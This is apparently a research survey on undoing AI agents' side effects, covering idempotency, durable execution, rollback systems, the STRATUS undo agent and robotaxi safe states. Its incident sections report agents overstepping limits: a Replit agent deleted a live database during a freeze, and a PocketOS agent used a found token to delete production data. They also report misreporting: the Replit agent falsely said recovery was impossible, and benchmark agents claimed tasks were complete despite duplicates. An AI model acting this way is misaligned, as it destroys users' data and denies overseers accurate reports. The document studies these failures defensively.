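- **A random key chosen during the run** works as long as the agent remembers it. A restore to an earlier point erases it unless the harness has stored it elsewhere.
- **A key computed from the whole request** survives a restore, but a small change in wording produces a different key. Two payments that the user really wants, with identical details, also get the same key, so the second never happens.
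- **A key computed from selected fields**, such as the amount and recipient, tolerates rewording. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes this design, with a default window of 24 hours for detecting duplicates. A team that restores Friday's run on Monday would be outside that window.
- **A key based on the step number** tolerates rewording too, provided the agent repeats its steps in the same order. If it pays the electricity bill at the step where it previously paid the rent, the bank will see the wrong key.

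### What durable execution guarantees

Durable-execution software, such as Temporal and Azure Durable Functions, automates log-based recovery for long-running programs. The engine records the result of each completed step in a permanent history. After a crash, it reruns the program from the beginning, on another machine if necessary, and supplies the recorded results instead of repeating those steps, until the program reaches the point where it left off and continues. This works only if the controlling code is deterministic, so the programmer must put anything unpredictable, such as a clock reading or a service call, into a recorded step.

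Durable execution works after a simple crash if the engine treats each call to the model as a recorded step. The engine then stores the model's request, including the bank reference, before the program sends it, so a rerun sends the same request. Zheng and colleagues count durable execution among the protections that fail for agents, because it relies on the caller behaving deterministically, but this is too pessimistic for a simple crash.

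The objection is stronger when someone deliberately goes back to a point before the recorded request. They may have good reasons, such as a wrong decision by the model or a malformed response in the history that would crash the program again on every rerun. They go back so that the model can write something new, which means the old reference is lost.

Durable execution also doesn't guarantee that an outside effect happens exactly once. Suppose the engine crashes after the bank has paid Bob but before recording the bank's answer. The history shows the step as unfinished, so the engine will normally run it again, and Bob gets paid twice unless an idempotency key prevents it. A programmer can forbid the repeat, but then Bob stays unpaid if the first request never reached the bank.

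*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), a fault-injection study of agents' tool calls, found that suppressing duplicates, as an idempotency key does, didn't reveal whether an action had succeeded. The runtime in the study recorded each intended action before sending it and queried the target service about it after a failure. When the experimenters removed that query, uncertain outcomes remained unresolved.

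### How often agents repeat an action

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measures what agents do when it is unclear whether a request took effect. Its benchmark, LIMBO, simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and records every effect in a ledger hidden from the agent. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine recent models. No episode involved a restore, so the agents could remember their earlier attempts.

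How often frontier models duplicated an action depended heavily on the fault. When the service carried out a request but its reply got lost, they duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes, because they usually checked before trying again. The rate was 56% when the request timed out but took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it. An agent that checked too early found no charge and sent a second request, and then both went through.

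The rate was 74% when the network delivered one request twice. The agent received an ordinary success response, so it had no reason to investigate. Eight of the nine models had a rate of 74% or 75%, because the result depended on whether the service accepted a key and the agent had sent one.

Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of late requests. Imagine two cases that look the same to the agent. In one, the network has lost the request, and in the other, the request will take effect after a delay δ. Suppose that the agent always completes the task within time T in the first case. To do that, it must send the request again. It can't tell the cases apart in time, so it also sends the request again in the second case. If new records take up to λ to appear when the agent looks for them, a duplicate is certain whenever

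$$\delta > T + \lambda.$$

Waiting helps if the agent knows the longest possible delay. With the fixed 90-second delay, a policy that waited at least two minutes before checking got the task exactly right 99% of the time. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a policy that assumed a maximum of one hour got it exactly right 84% of the time and took an average of 50 simulated minutes per episode. With keys available on every write and a harness that attached them, the success rate was 94% and the average time was 1.5 minutes.

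In most of the experiments, only billing and one social network accepted keys. Li then changed the services so that every write that needed a key could take one, but didn't force the agents to use them. Duplicates fell from 28% of episodes to 4%. For four models together, the rates by fault were:

| What happened to the request | Duplicates, few services accept keys | Duplicates, all accept keys |
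|---|---|---|
| Carried out, reply lost | 9% | 4% |
| Carried out, but server reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| Batch interrupted halfway | 25% | 0% |
| Still on its way | 61% | 9% |
| Delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

When agents retried late requests with the original key, none of the 432 retries produced a duplicate. Only two retries replaced an existing key with a new one, and both caused duplicates. Most of the remaining problems came from 56 retries where the first attempt had no key. So agents that remember a key nearly always reuse it, whereas the restored agents in the bank test never did. This is a good reason to store keys in the harness, outside the state that a restore rewinds.

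Li found that giving agents a way to check results could lead to more duplicate writes. Agents duplicated 28% of non-idempotent writes they could look up immediately, but only 13% of those they couldn't look up at all. When they had no way to check, they usually asked a human operator. The operator in LIMBO always answered truthfully, but real operators may not. Users can't rely on the agent's final report either, because agents declared the task complete in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

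*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested lost replies on 12 tasks. It paired each run with a fault-free run of the same task and random seed to separate poor recovery from a general inability to do the task. The simplest recovery method repeated a failed call up to three times without checking whether it had worked. This produced a duplicate effect in 53% of trials with two small Llama models and 58% with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2.

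These rates are far above Li's 0.5% duplicate rate for lost replies, probably because the frontier models in LIMBO checked before retrying. When Li's harness repeated failed calls automatically, before the model saw any error, duplicates rose to 50%. Client software often retries automatically by default, so a team may have this problem without having decided to use retries.

Adding idempotency keys to every call lowered the small models' duplicate rate only from 53% to 45%, because just three of the 12 services in UndoBench supported them. Those three services had no duplicates. When Sah and colleagues made all 12 services honour keys, the commercial models produced no duplicates and recovered in 97% of the trials they could complete without a fault. With only 12 tasks, the overall rates depend a lot on which services the benchmark includes, so 53% isn't an estimate of how often agents duplicate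 payments in practice.

Keys also didn't help when an operation stopped halfway. In four tasks that involved several changes, repeating the call never recovered the operation, with or without a key. A method that inspected the service first could finish a cloud deployment but failed on the other three tasks. In one of them, the interrupted operation had left a lock file that blocked Git, and the recovery method had no way to remove it.

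### Faults in agent frameworks

Zheng and colleagues also searched for reports of repeated or misplaced effects in 12 agent frameworks and tools. They list at least 45 issues and say that none of the 12 enforces exactly-once behaviour for tool calls. In LangGraph, tools can run again when a paused workflow resumes, and a maintainer confirmed the fault and said it would be hard to fix. CrewAI users reported repeated runs and emails sent twice. In Cursor, undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of unrelated agents. Google warns in its Agent Development Kit documentation that rewinding a session can't undo external effects.

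The count shows that such faults are widespread, but it doesn't measure how often they occur. It also mixes several kinds of fault, including some that don't depend on a restore. For example, the LiveKit report that the survey cites is about duplicate requests to the model and doubled costs, and the n8n report is about repeated charges when a notification arrives twice.

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) looks more directly at recovery in real use. It covers 50 agent harnesses and runtimes, 38 of which had public reports of someone using a recovery feature. Of the 128 reports, recovery failed in 45, was partial in 54, and succeeded fully in 29 (23%). The true success rate is probably higher, because people seldom file a report when an undo button works. Some of the failures involved no outside service. When a user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit, they also lost their own unsaved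 changes to the repository. In Kilo Code, reverting the main agent's edits left those of its sub-agents in place.

### Replay or fork

Zheng's group proposes a remedy, ACRFence, that keeps a log of irreversible tool calls outside the agent's restorable state. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. It ignores fields that normally change between attempts, such as references and timestamps, and looks at those that reflect what the user wants, such as the amount and recipient.

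If the new call means the same as an old one, ACRFence returns the recorded response without contacting the service, which is a replay. The restored agent would receive the bank's original confirmation, and Bob would get $500 once. If the call means something different, ACRFence blocks it, shows the earlier record and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch, or fork. It would also warn an agent that a single-use approval in its restored state has already served its purpose. (The service that accepts approvals should keep its own list of used ones. In the experiments, a service with such a list rejected every reuse.)

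This design assumes that every irreversible call goes through the log and that the comparing model judges intent correctly, such as whether a second identical payment to Bob is a mistaken repeat or another payment he is owed. It also needs a recorded response. If the crash came before the bank's reply, the log contains a request with no outcome, and the harness still has to ask the bank. Zheng and colleagues have not built ACRFence yet, so nobody knows how often its judgments would be wrong.

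An agent also needs to be told what the restore didn't change. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) tested agents after an error had already affected their environment. They recovered in 51% of cases with a neutral note in their history, 66% with a truthful note that gave the correct value, and 44% when the history presented that value as something the agent had already put in place. A real harness may not have the correct value, but it can avoid recording a repair that hasn't happened. Planarian similarly keeps the agent's memory of failed attempts when it rolls back the environment.

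### Holding effects back until the end

Restoring an agent is much easier if nothing leaves the system before the agent has finished. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. The agent edits a separate copy of its files, and Cordon holds outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. It also tracks which results influenced which later actions. At the end, it checks everything together and either releases the effects or discards them.

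A check of the whole task can catch problems that are not visible in any single call. For example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each action is reasonable on its own, but the message may reveal the secret, even if it is reworded.

Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows, and without Cordon the agent carried out the harmful effect in all of them. Simplified versions of existing defences prevented the effect in 14 workflows, while Cordon prevented it in all 45. The researchers built the workflows around the kinds of multi-step risk that Cordon checks for, so the result is weak evidence about unforeseen risks, as with the injected faults in Paul and Nandy's study. Mean task time rose by 23%, from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, in a version where someone approved every risky workflow.

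An outbox would prevent the double payment to Bob if the agent crashed before the end of the task, because the first request would still be in the outbox, unsent. But the agent was also supposed to confirm the receipt after paying, and it can't do that until the payment is sent. When a later step needs a real reply, the designer must split the task into several transactions so that some effects are released early.

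Cordon may also send the payment and crash before hearing back, leaving it unclear whether the payment went through. To handle this, Cordon attaches a key to each effect. After a crash, it resends an effect that may have gone out only if there is evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Otherwise, it leaves the case for someone to investigate. All of this applies only to tools whose effects Cordon can see and delay.

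### Checking a restore before it happens

A restore can also break rules that cover a whole task, even if no request is duplicated. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase, chooses supplier R and authorises the payment. It then restores the checkpoint to compare supplier L and tries to merge that branch into the current one. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or payment, so the agent could ask for approval twice or pay both suppliers.

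The checker uses a record that the agent can't alter. This record contains the task's structure, the results still required, the actions already authorised and the rules in force. It also links calls that refer to the same action, so that a restored request to "approve purchase 42" reuses the earlier approval. An ordinary log isn't enough, because two records with the same calls and authorisations can require opposite answers if these links differ.

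When the agent requests a restore, fork or merge, the checker lists every way to finish the task within the rules. It then removes any that could make a required result impossible to finish safely. The agent may next do only what the remaining options allow. If none remain, the checker rejects the request and returns a proof that others can verify.

The proof is useful because two plans can each be acceptable but impossible to combine. Suppose a normal software release needs approval before deployment, while an emergency release needs deployment first and a report afterwards. If the workflow must keep both plans possible, the runtime cannot respond safely when the agent tries to deploy before approval. Allowing the deployment breaks the normal plan, and blocking it makes the emergency plan impossible, so the checker rejects the combination.

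The checker's answers are exact only if every tool call passes through a trusted runtime and someone has registered the possible workflow and the purchasing rules in advance. These conditions are realistic for a school's purchases, but much less so for an agent that invents its plan as it goes. The checker can ensure that the runtime authorises a payment only once, but the network may still lose the reply or deliver the request twice, so the supplier's bank still needs an idempotency key.

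### Compensating for what has already happened

If an effect has already gone out, the remaining option is compensation. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem gave this idea a standard form in 1987 with the saga. They wanted to avoid locking a database for hours during one long transaction, so they split it into short transactions T₁ to Tₙ, each of which takes effect immediately. The designer supplies a compensating transaction Cᵢ for each step that may need reversing. If the saga can't continue after step j, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

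$$T_1,\,T_2,\,\ldots,\,T_j,\,C_j,\,\ldots,\,C_2,\,C_1.$$

Compensation leaves the system in a state the designer considers acceptable, which may differ from the original state. If a bank reverses a transfer to Bob, his statement will still show both the transfer and the reversal, and he may have spent the money before the reversal. For this reason, LIMBO counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate. Some actions, such as sending an email, have no good compensation. A compensating action can also fail, or its reply can be lost, so it needs an idempotency key too.

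Planarian combines sagas with ordinary checkpoints. It places a proxy between the agent and a database and turns each change into three statements that take effect together: one saves the affected rows, one makes the change, and one records which rows it touched. To roll back, the proxy goes through the changes in reverse, restoring old rows and deleting new ones. Planarian then restores the agent's files and running processes to the same point in time. On 50 database tasks, this added 3% to completion time.

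If the proxy can't compensate for a request, it rejects the request before anything happens. This is safe but limits what the agent can do. The prototype supports only SQL, the standard database language, so it couldn't reverse the payment to Bob. Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody else changes the data the agent uses. If the agent edits a customer's address and someone else then corrects it, a rollback would restore the old row and erase the correction.

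To cover more services, someone has to define a reverse action for each tool. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) proposes that tools declare their reverse actions through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools, so that a program outside the model can log what the agent does and run the reversals. Recovery then does not depend on the judgment of the agent that made the mistake, but it does depend on the declared action reversing the original. Reversal is easier in cloud configuration than in payments, because many configuration changes have an obvious reverse. STRATUS, a system of agents that repairs cloud services, relies on undoing its own changes.

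## Undoing changes in cloud repair and in the Replit database deletion

In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested undo under tightly controlled conditions in a group of agents that repairs cloud services. On one benchmark, the agents solved 69% of the problems with undo and 23% without it.

Two well-known incidents happened under much looser conditions. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, whose software builds apps from plain-language requests, deleted a customer's live database and then falsely told him that it couldn't be restored. In April 2026, a different agent deleted another company's live database, and the same command apparently deleted all the recent backups too.

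### How STRATUS reverses a failed repair

STRATUS maintains services on Kubernetes, software that keeps applications running across many machines. An operator declares what the service should look like, such as three copies of a web server with certain settings, and Kubernetes keeps adjusting the real system to match. The programs run in small units called pods, which Kubernetes can stop and replace.

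Ordinary code decides which of four agents runs next:

- The detection agent watches logs, alerts and other measurements for signs of failure.
- The diagnosis agent looks for the faulty component and the cause.
- The mitigation agent plans a repair and carries it out.
- The undo agent reverses a repair that has gone badly.

Only the mitigation and undo agents can change anything, and they can never do so at the same time. For now, the undo agent works mechanically through a list of changes, but Chen and colleagues made it a separate agent so that they could give it a cleverer policy later.

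Each repair is a transaction of at most 20 commands. Before the first command, STRATUS records the state s of the system and its severity,

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|,$$

where |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service agreements, |L| the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights are positive. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite. After the last command, STRATUS measures the severity again. If it is no higher than before, the changes stay. If it is higher, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

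Chen and colleagues call the resulting guarantee transactional no-regression, meaning that between transactions the system is never in a worse state, by this measure, than when the detection agent first found the failure. They prove this step by step. Reading the system changes nothing, a transaction whose changes are kept can't have raised the severity, and one whose changes are undone returns the system to its earlier state.

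In one example, moving work off a faulty machine temporarily raises the severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, so the change stays. In another, installing a bad version of a program raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15. The other agents never see the severity of 30, but customers experience it until the undo finishes. The rule also accepts a repair that leaves the severity unchanged, so STRATUS could replace one problem with another that is equally severe.

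In the experiments, STRATUS used undo more freely than this rule requires. When an attempt failed to fix the problem, STRATUS went back to the starting state and tried another plan, up to nine times.

### An undo for every permitted action

Whenever the mitigation agent changes something, STRATUS records the command, the type of resource and the resource's earlier state in an entry on top of a stack. The undo agent takes entries off the top. If the mitigation agent has changed the same component twice, the undo agent restores the state before the second change and then the state before the first. It doesn't change the rest of the system.

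STRATUS allows only actions that can be undone. It makes some destructive actions reversible, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It blocks others, and Chen and colleagues give the example of deleting a namespace, the group of resources that makes up an application.

STRATUS also bans many other commands for reasons unrelated to undo. It bans interactive sessions because the agent can't take part in them and would hang. Without the command restrictions, about one in ten commands from the GPT-4o version of STRATUS would have hung the system. It bans loops and chained commands because nobody could check every possible combination in advance.

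The undo is less exact than the proof assumes. For example, the mitigation agent is allowed to delete a pod because Kubernetes can start a replacement, but anything the old pod held only in memory is lost. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that application data and outside interactions may need compensating actions instead, and that their rules may not catch every destructive command.

### Results with and without undo

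AIOpsLab and ITBench are benchmarks that inject faults, such as a wrong port number, into emulated cloud applications and ask an agent to repair them. AIOpsLab has 13 repair problems and ITBench has 18. With the model GPT-4o, the success rates were:

| System | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, one attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
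| The benchmark's own agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| Flash | 38.5% | not tested |
| ReAct | 23.1% | not tested |

On AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved two problems when it had only one attempt. Retrying from where the last attempt ended solved one more, while retrying from the original state solved seven more. This is probably because failed repairs left damage that made later attempts harder. Retrying was slow and fairly expensive. STRATUS took 812 seconds and $0.88 per problem, compared with 223 seconds and $0.21 for AIOpsLab's own agent.

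The size of the gain is uncertain because the test had only 13 problems. The researchers tried five temperature settings on these problems, and the success rate ranged from 33.3% to 69.2%. The headline figure comes from the best setting. At a temperature of 0.4, STRATUS did no better than AIOpsLab's own agent did at a temperature of zero.

On ITBench, removing undo didn't change the success rate. STRATUS solved eight problems by restarting pods, which worked because the benchmark's fault injector didn't recognise the replacement pods. A restart leaves little to undo, and it wouldn't fix a lasting misconfiguration or a broken disk in a real data centre.

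Chen and colleagues argue that undo still matters there because repairs can have side effects that don't trigger an alert. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a side effect that doesn't affect alerts, service agreements or machines doesn't affect the severity, so it would never trigger an undo by itself. It would disappear only if the attempt failed for another reason and STRATUS reversed everything.

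### What makes undo work there

STRATUS can rely on undo because three conditions hold, at least approximately. One is that it is permitted only a fixed set of actions, so its designers can attach an undo to each one in advance. A coding agent with a command line and a password isn't limited to such a set.

The state of the system can also be measured, but one kind of measurement is not enough. In one problem, a program was wrongly configured, and 115 of 117 test requests failed even though all the pods looked healthy. STRATUS kept working, found the program and replaced it, and then all 120 test requests succeeded.

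Even a good set of measurements has gaps. For example, deleting an old backup might not trigger an alert, break a service agreement or disable a machine. Its measured severity could then be zero, and only the rules about permitted actions would protect the backup.

STRATUS uses a lock to get exclusive access while it changes the system, but the lock only controls its own agents, so an undo could still erase an engineer's changes, as a Planarian rollback could. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes the same problem when several agents write to shared systems at once, since aborting one agent's task must not undo another's work. It proposes giving each task an identifier and passing that identifier to every system the task touches, so that an orchestrator can find and reverse only that task's changes. How much of a long task to reverse, and when to let the agent repair the damage instead,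 remain open questions.

### A deletion during a freeze

Jason Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025, he spent nine days building an app on Replit by telling its agent what he wanted. He had declared a freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. According to Tom's Hardware, he discovered on the ninth day that the agent had deleted a live database. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

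The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. But in a post of 18 July that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked.

Two days later, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database (the one that holds live data) and wrote that this "should never be possible". Replit's spokesperson, Patrick Purvis, said in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that checkpoints had reversed the deletion and that the agent had "hallucinated" when it told Lemkin otherwise.

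SaaStr described the agent's behaviour more harshly, as lying and trying to hide the deletion. Either way, a user who believed the agent could have given up on data that was still there.

The accounts also differ on who recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin did it manually, while a blog post, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit. Both could be right if Lemkin used Replit's rollback feature himself.

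The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes as well as code. The rollback also resets the agent's conversation, so the agent may have no record of the deletion afterwards.

### What Replit changed

Masad announced separate databases for development and production, improvements to rollback, and a planning-only mode that lets users work with the agent without risking live code. The planning-only mode can enforce a freeze by removing the agent's ability to make changes, rather than relying on the agent to follow an instruction, as Lemkin's freeze did. Replit also had the agent search the documentation before answering questions about recovery.

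Replit separated the databases gradually, starting with a test version for new apps, according to Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*, a summary of the company's announcement. Changes made with the agent can still reach the live database. According to Replit's current documentation, when a user publishes an app, any changes made with the agent to the structure of the development database also apply to the production database, including deleted columns and tables. Emptying a table during development would not affect the live data, but deleting the table could erase that data when the user next publishes the app, unless the user or the software catches the change first.

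Separation also means that restoring the development database no longer restores live data. The production database needs recovery copies of its own.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026. The database was hosted on Railway, a cloud provider.

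The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS kept the token for managing web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete volumes. The agent sent a single request, Railway asked for no confirmation, and the database was gone within nine seconds.

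The backups appeared to be gone too. Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, and its documentation warned that wiping a volume deleted all its backups. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Restoring the old copy also left the database inconsistent with external systems. The payment company Stripe was still billing some newer customers who had no account in the restored database.

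Railway eventually recovered the data. Crane wrote that the request had deleted the backups, but in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that it only made them "look unavailable" in the customer's dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps separate off-site disaster backups for every customer, but does not say which copy its engineers used.

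Crane also wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit one to a single project or environment, but conceded that the process didn't make this obvious. That limit might not have helped. If PocketOS needed the token to manage its live service's domains, a token limited to the live environment could presumably still have deleted the live volume, unless it was also limited to managing domains.

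### A copy the agent can't delete

Keeping a backup in the same volume as the data invites a common-cause failure, because a single command can delete both.

Recovery records inside an agent's own software can have the same weakness. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) describes DeepSeek Harness, which keeps its sessions and its recovery log in one process. In a fault test, the harness lost every session the fault affected.

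A backup in another data centre would survive a fire, but an agent could still delete it with a token that covers both places. The backup is safe from the agent only if no credential the agent holds or can find gives access to it or allows changes that shorten how long the provider keeps it.

Railway partly did this in response. Its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could cancel them, but its API deleted volumes immediately. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), both now have the delay. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also delays the deletion of backups. These delays are much like STRATUS moving a file instead of deleting it.

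Delaying a deletion helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the delay ends. Crane noticed almost at once because the service had lost its data. But the silent failures in Paul and Nandy's incidents took 4.2 days on average to detect, which is longer than a 48-hour delay would allow. If an agent deleted a rarely used archive, the loss could easily go unnoticed in the same way.

Backups also don't restrict the agent's authority to act. Pan and colleagues list transactional no-regression and rollback as controls for an agent whose working loop fails, for example because it retries endlessly or skips a check. They treat unauthorised action as a separate kind of failure, which calls for minimal permissions and checks that the agent can't waive. In both incidents, the agent took an unauthorised action, and recovering the data did nothing to prevent a repeat.

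### Who holds the copy and whose report counts

| | STRATUS | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the recovery copy | STRATUS's software | Replit | Railway |
| Who decided that recovery was needed | A rule based on severity | Lemkin | Crane |
| What they relied on at first | Alerts, test requests and pod status | The agent's statement | Railway's dashboard and documentation |

STRATUS tests its agents' repairs before accepting them. In one published run, the mitigation agent wrote a diagnosis and a plan, changed nothing, and submitted this as its solution. The system then sent 117 test requests, all of which failed, and rejected the submission. STRATUS went on to solve the problem, but it took 152 steps and cost $6.70.

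Lemkin relied on the agent that had caused the damage to tell him whether he could repair it. Replit's change should make the agent's answers more accurate, but documentation describes what the product can do in general and can't show whether a particular database has an intact checkpoint. The harness could look up the available checkpoints itself and list them for the user. Restoring one into a separate database would better test whether it is intact.

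People can also be wrong about what is recoverable. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked about a volume deleted on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. If Railway kept off-site copies for every customer, as Abdelwahab writes, some of that data may still have existed, but the thread doesn't show whether it did.

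After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain its actions. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane presents this reply as a confession. The listed rules can be checked against the project's files, but the agent's account of its motives is harder to verify, because a model can write a plausible explanation of a decision without access to what caused it. The record of the request to Railway is better evidence because it shows, independently of the agent's account, which volume the agent deleted and that the token was valid.

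## Stopping as a safe state, from robotaxis to software agents

A crash can't be undone, so the designers of driverless taxis have to decide in advance what a car should do when something goes wrong. They nearly always choose to have it stop. Two incidents in San Francisco show the limits of stopping. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. In December 2025, cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at dark traffic lights to wait for human advice. So many waited at once that they added to the gridlock, and stalled cars delayed an ambulance and several buses.

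### Some stops need a working car

A robotaxi is a compound AI system. Its perception software turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) into a list of nearby objects. Prediction software estimates where each object will go next, and planning software chooses a path. Remote staff answer queries the car sends when its software can't choose an action with enough confidence.

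A robotaxi's safe state is usually called the "minimal risk condition", a term from J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation published by the engineering association SAE. According to Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the term means only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has pushed for four years to add to the definition a minimum standard that the stopped car must meet. Without one, a car stopped in a busy traffic lane can arguably count as having reached its safe state.

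Systems differ in how much has to work for them to reach a safe state. Many nuclear reactors shut down even if the power fails, because the electromagnets holding up the control rods then let them drop. The reactor still needs cooling afterwards. An aircraft's flight controls have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a part fails.

A robotaxi is somewhere in between. It can stop where it is with little more than its brakes, but pulling over takes nearly all the software it uses for ordinary driving, because it has to find a free space, steer into it and avoid hitting anyone on the way.

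### The Cruise collision

The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the technical causes of the crash for Cruise, and a law firm investigated how Cruise had dealt with its regulators. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two reports into one timeline. The pedestrian was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which had nobody in it. The Nissan's driver fled.

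| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.3 | The car correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The car sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop on top of her |
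| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Under 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and sound |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts the car into a degraded mode |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. The mistake the car made after its first stop matters more for the idea of a safe state.

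NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians, and Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that a collision detection subsystem determined what a car did after a crash. The car would often pull over out of traffic, but sometimes it would stay where it was, depending on who else was involved, which part of the car was hit, and how severe the crash seemed. In one crash, the subsystem wrongly registered a side impact and commanded the car to pull over.

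The pedestrian was so close that the car's body hid much of her from the lidar, and the software had begun losing track of her before the impact. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The car was also wrong about its own position, according to Exponent's report as described in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

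So the car relied on its picture of the scene to decide whether it could safely move, just after the collision had made that picture unreliable. Exponent found no failed hardware or software, but the design couldn't deal with a person under the car.

A much simpler signal ended the dragging. Her body resisted the car's motion, which made a front wheel spin, and the car responded to the slipping wheel by slowing to a stop. That check didn't depend on recognising a person. Without it, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

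Koopman recommends that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote staff before it moves. This car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. If it had waited about three more seconds, a remote operator would have been connected. One of the operators later recalled seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing the bumps.

Waiting would probably have helped, although the people in the system also performed badly that night. Staff at the remote centre described the crash as a "minor collision". According to the law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the first company-wide message about the dragging went out at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash.

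After the crash, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance was about 39% if the true rate was one per 10 million miles, and about 5% if it was one per 100 million. One collision isn't enough to determine the rate, but it makes the lower rate less plausible.

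The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, partly because, according to the DMV, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise's software fix would have kept the car where it was. But a stopped car may block traffic, and Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that city officials had documented dozens of such cases in the months before August 2023. Koopman suspects that criticism of stranded cars had encouraged Cruise to design a car that moved out of the way too readily.

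### Eight hundred cars at dark junctions

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from remote staff before it goes. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

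In answer to questions from the CPUC, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars coped for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual level and answers took longer, so some cars stood waiting at junctions. It was also getting dark by then, which may have increased the number of requests. Waymo suspended its ride service at 5:55 p.m. and had the cars park or return to their depots.

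The fleet recorded 1,593 stops, almost two per car, in which a car couldn't proceed for two minutes or more without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually continued by itself. Waymo notes that the count includes cars held up by ordinary congestion rather than dark signals.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on the city's emergency services. It identifies 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a unit on its way to a working fire. Seven incidents involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

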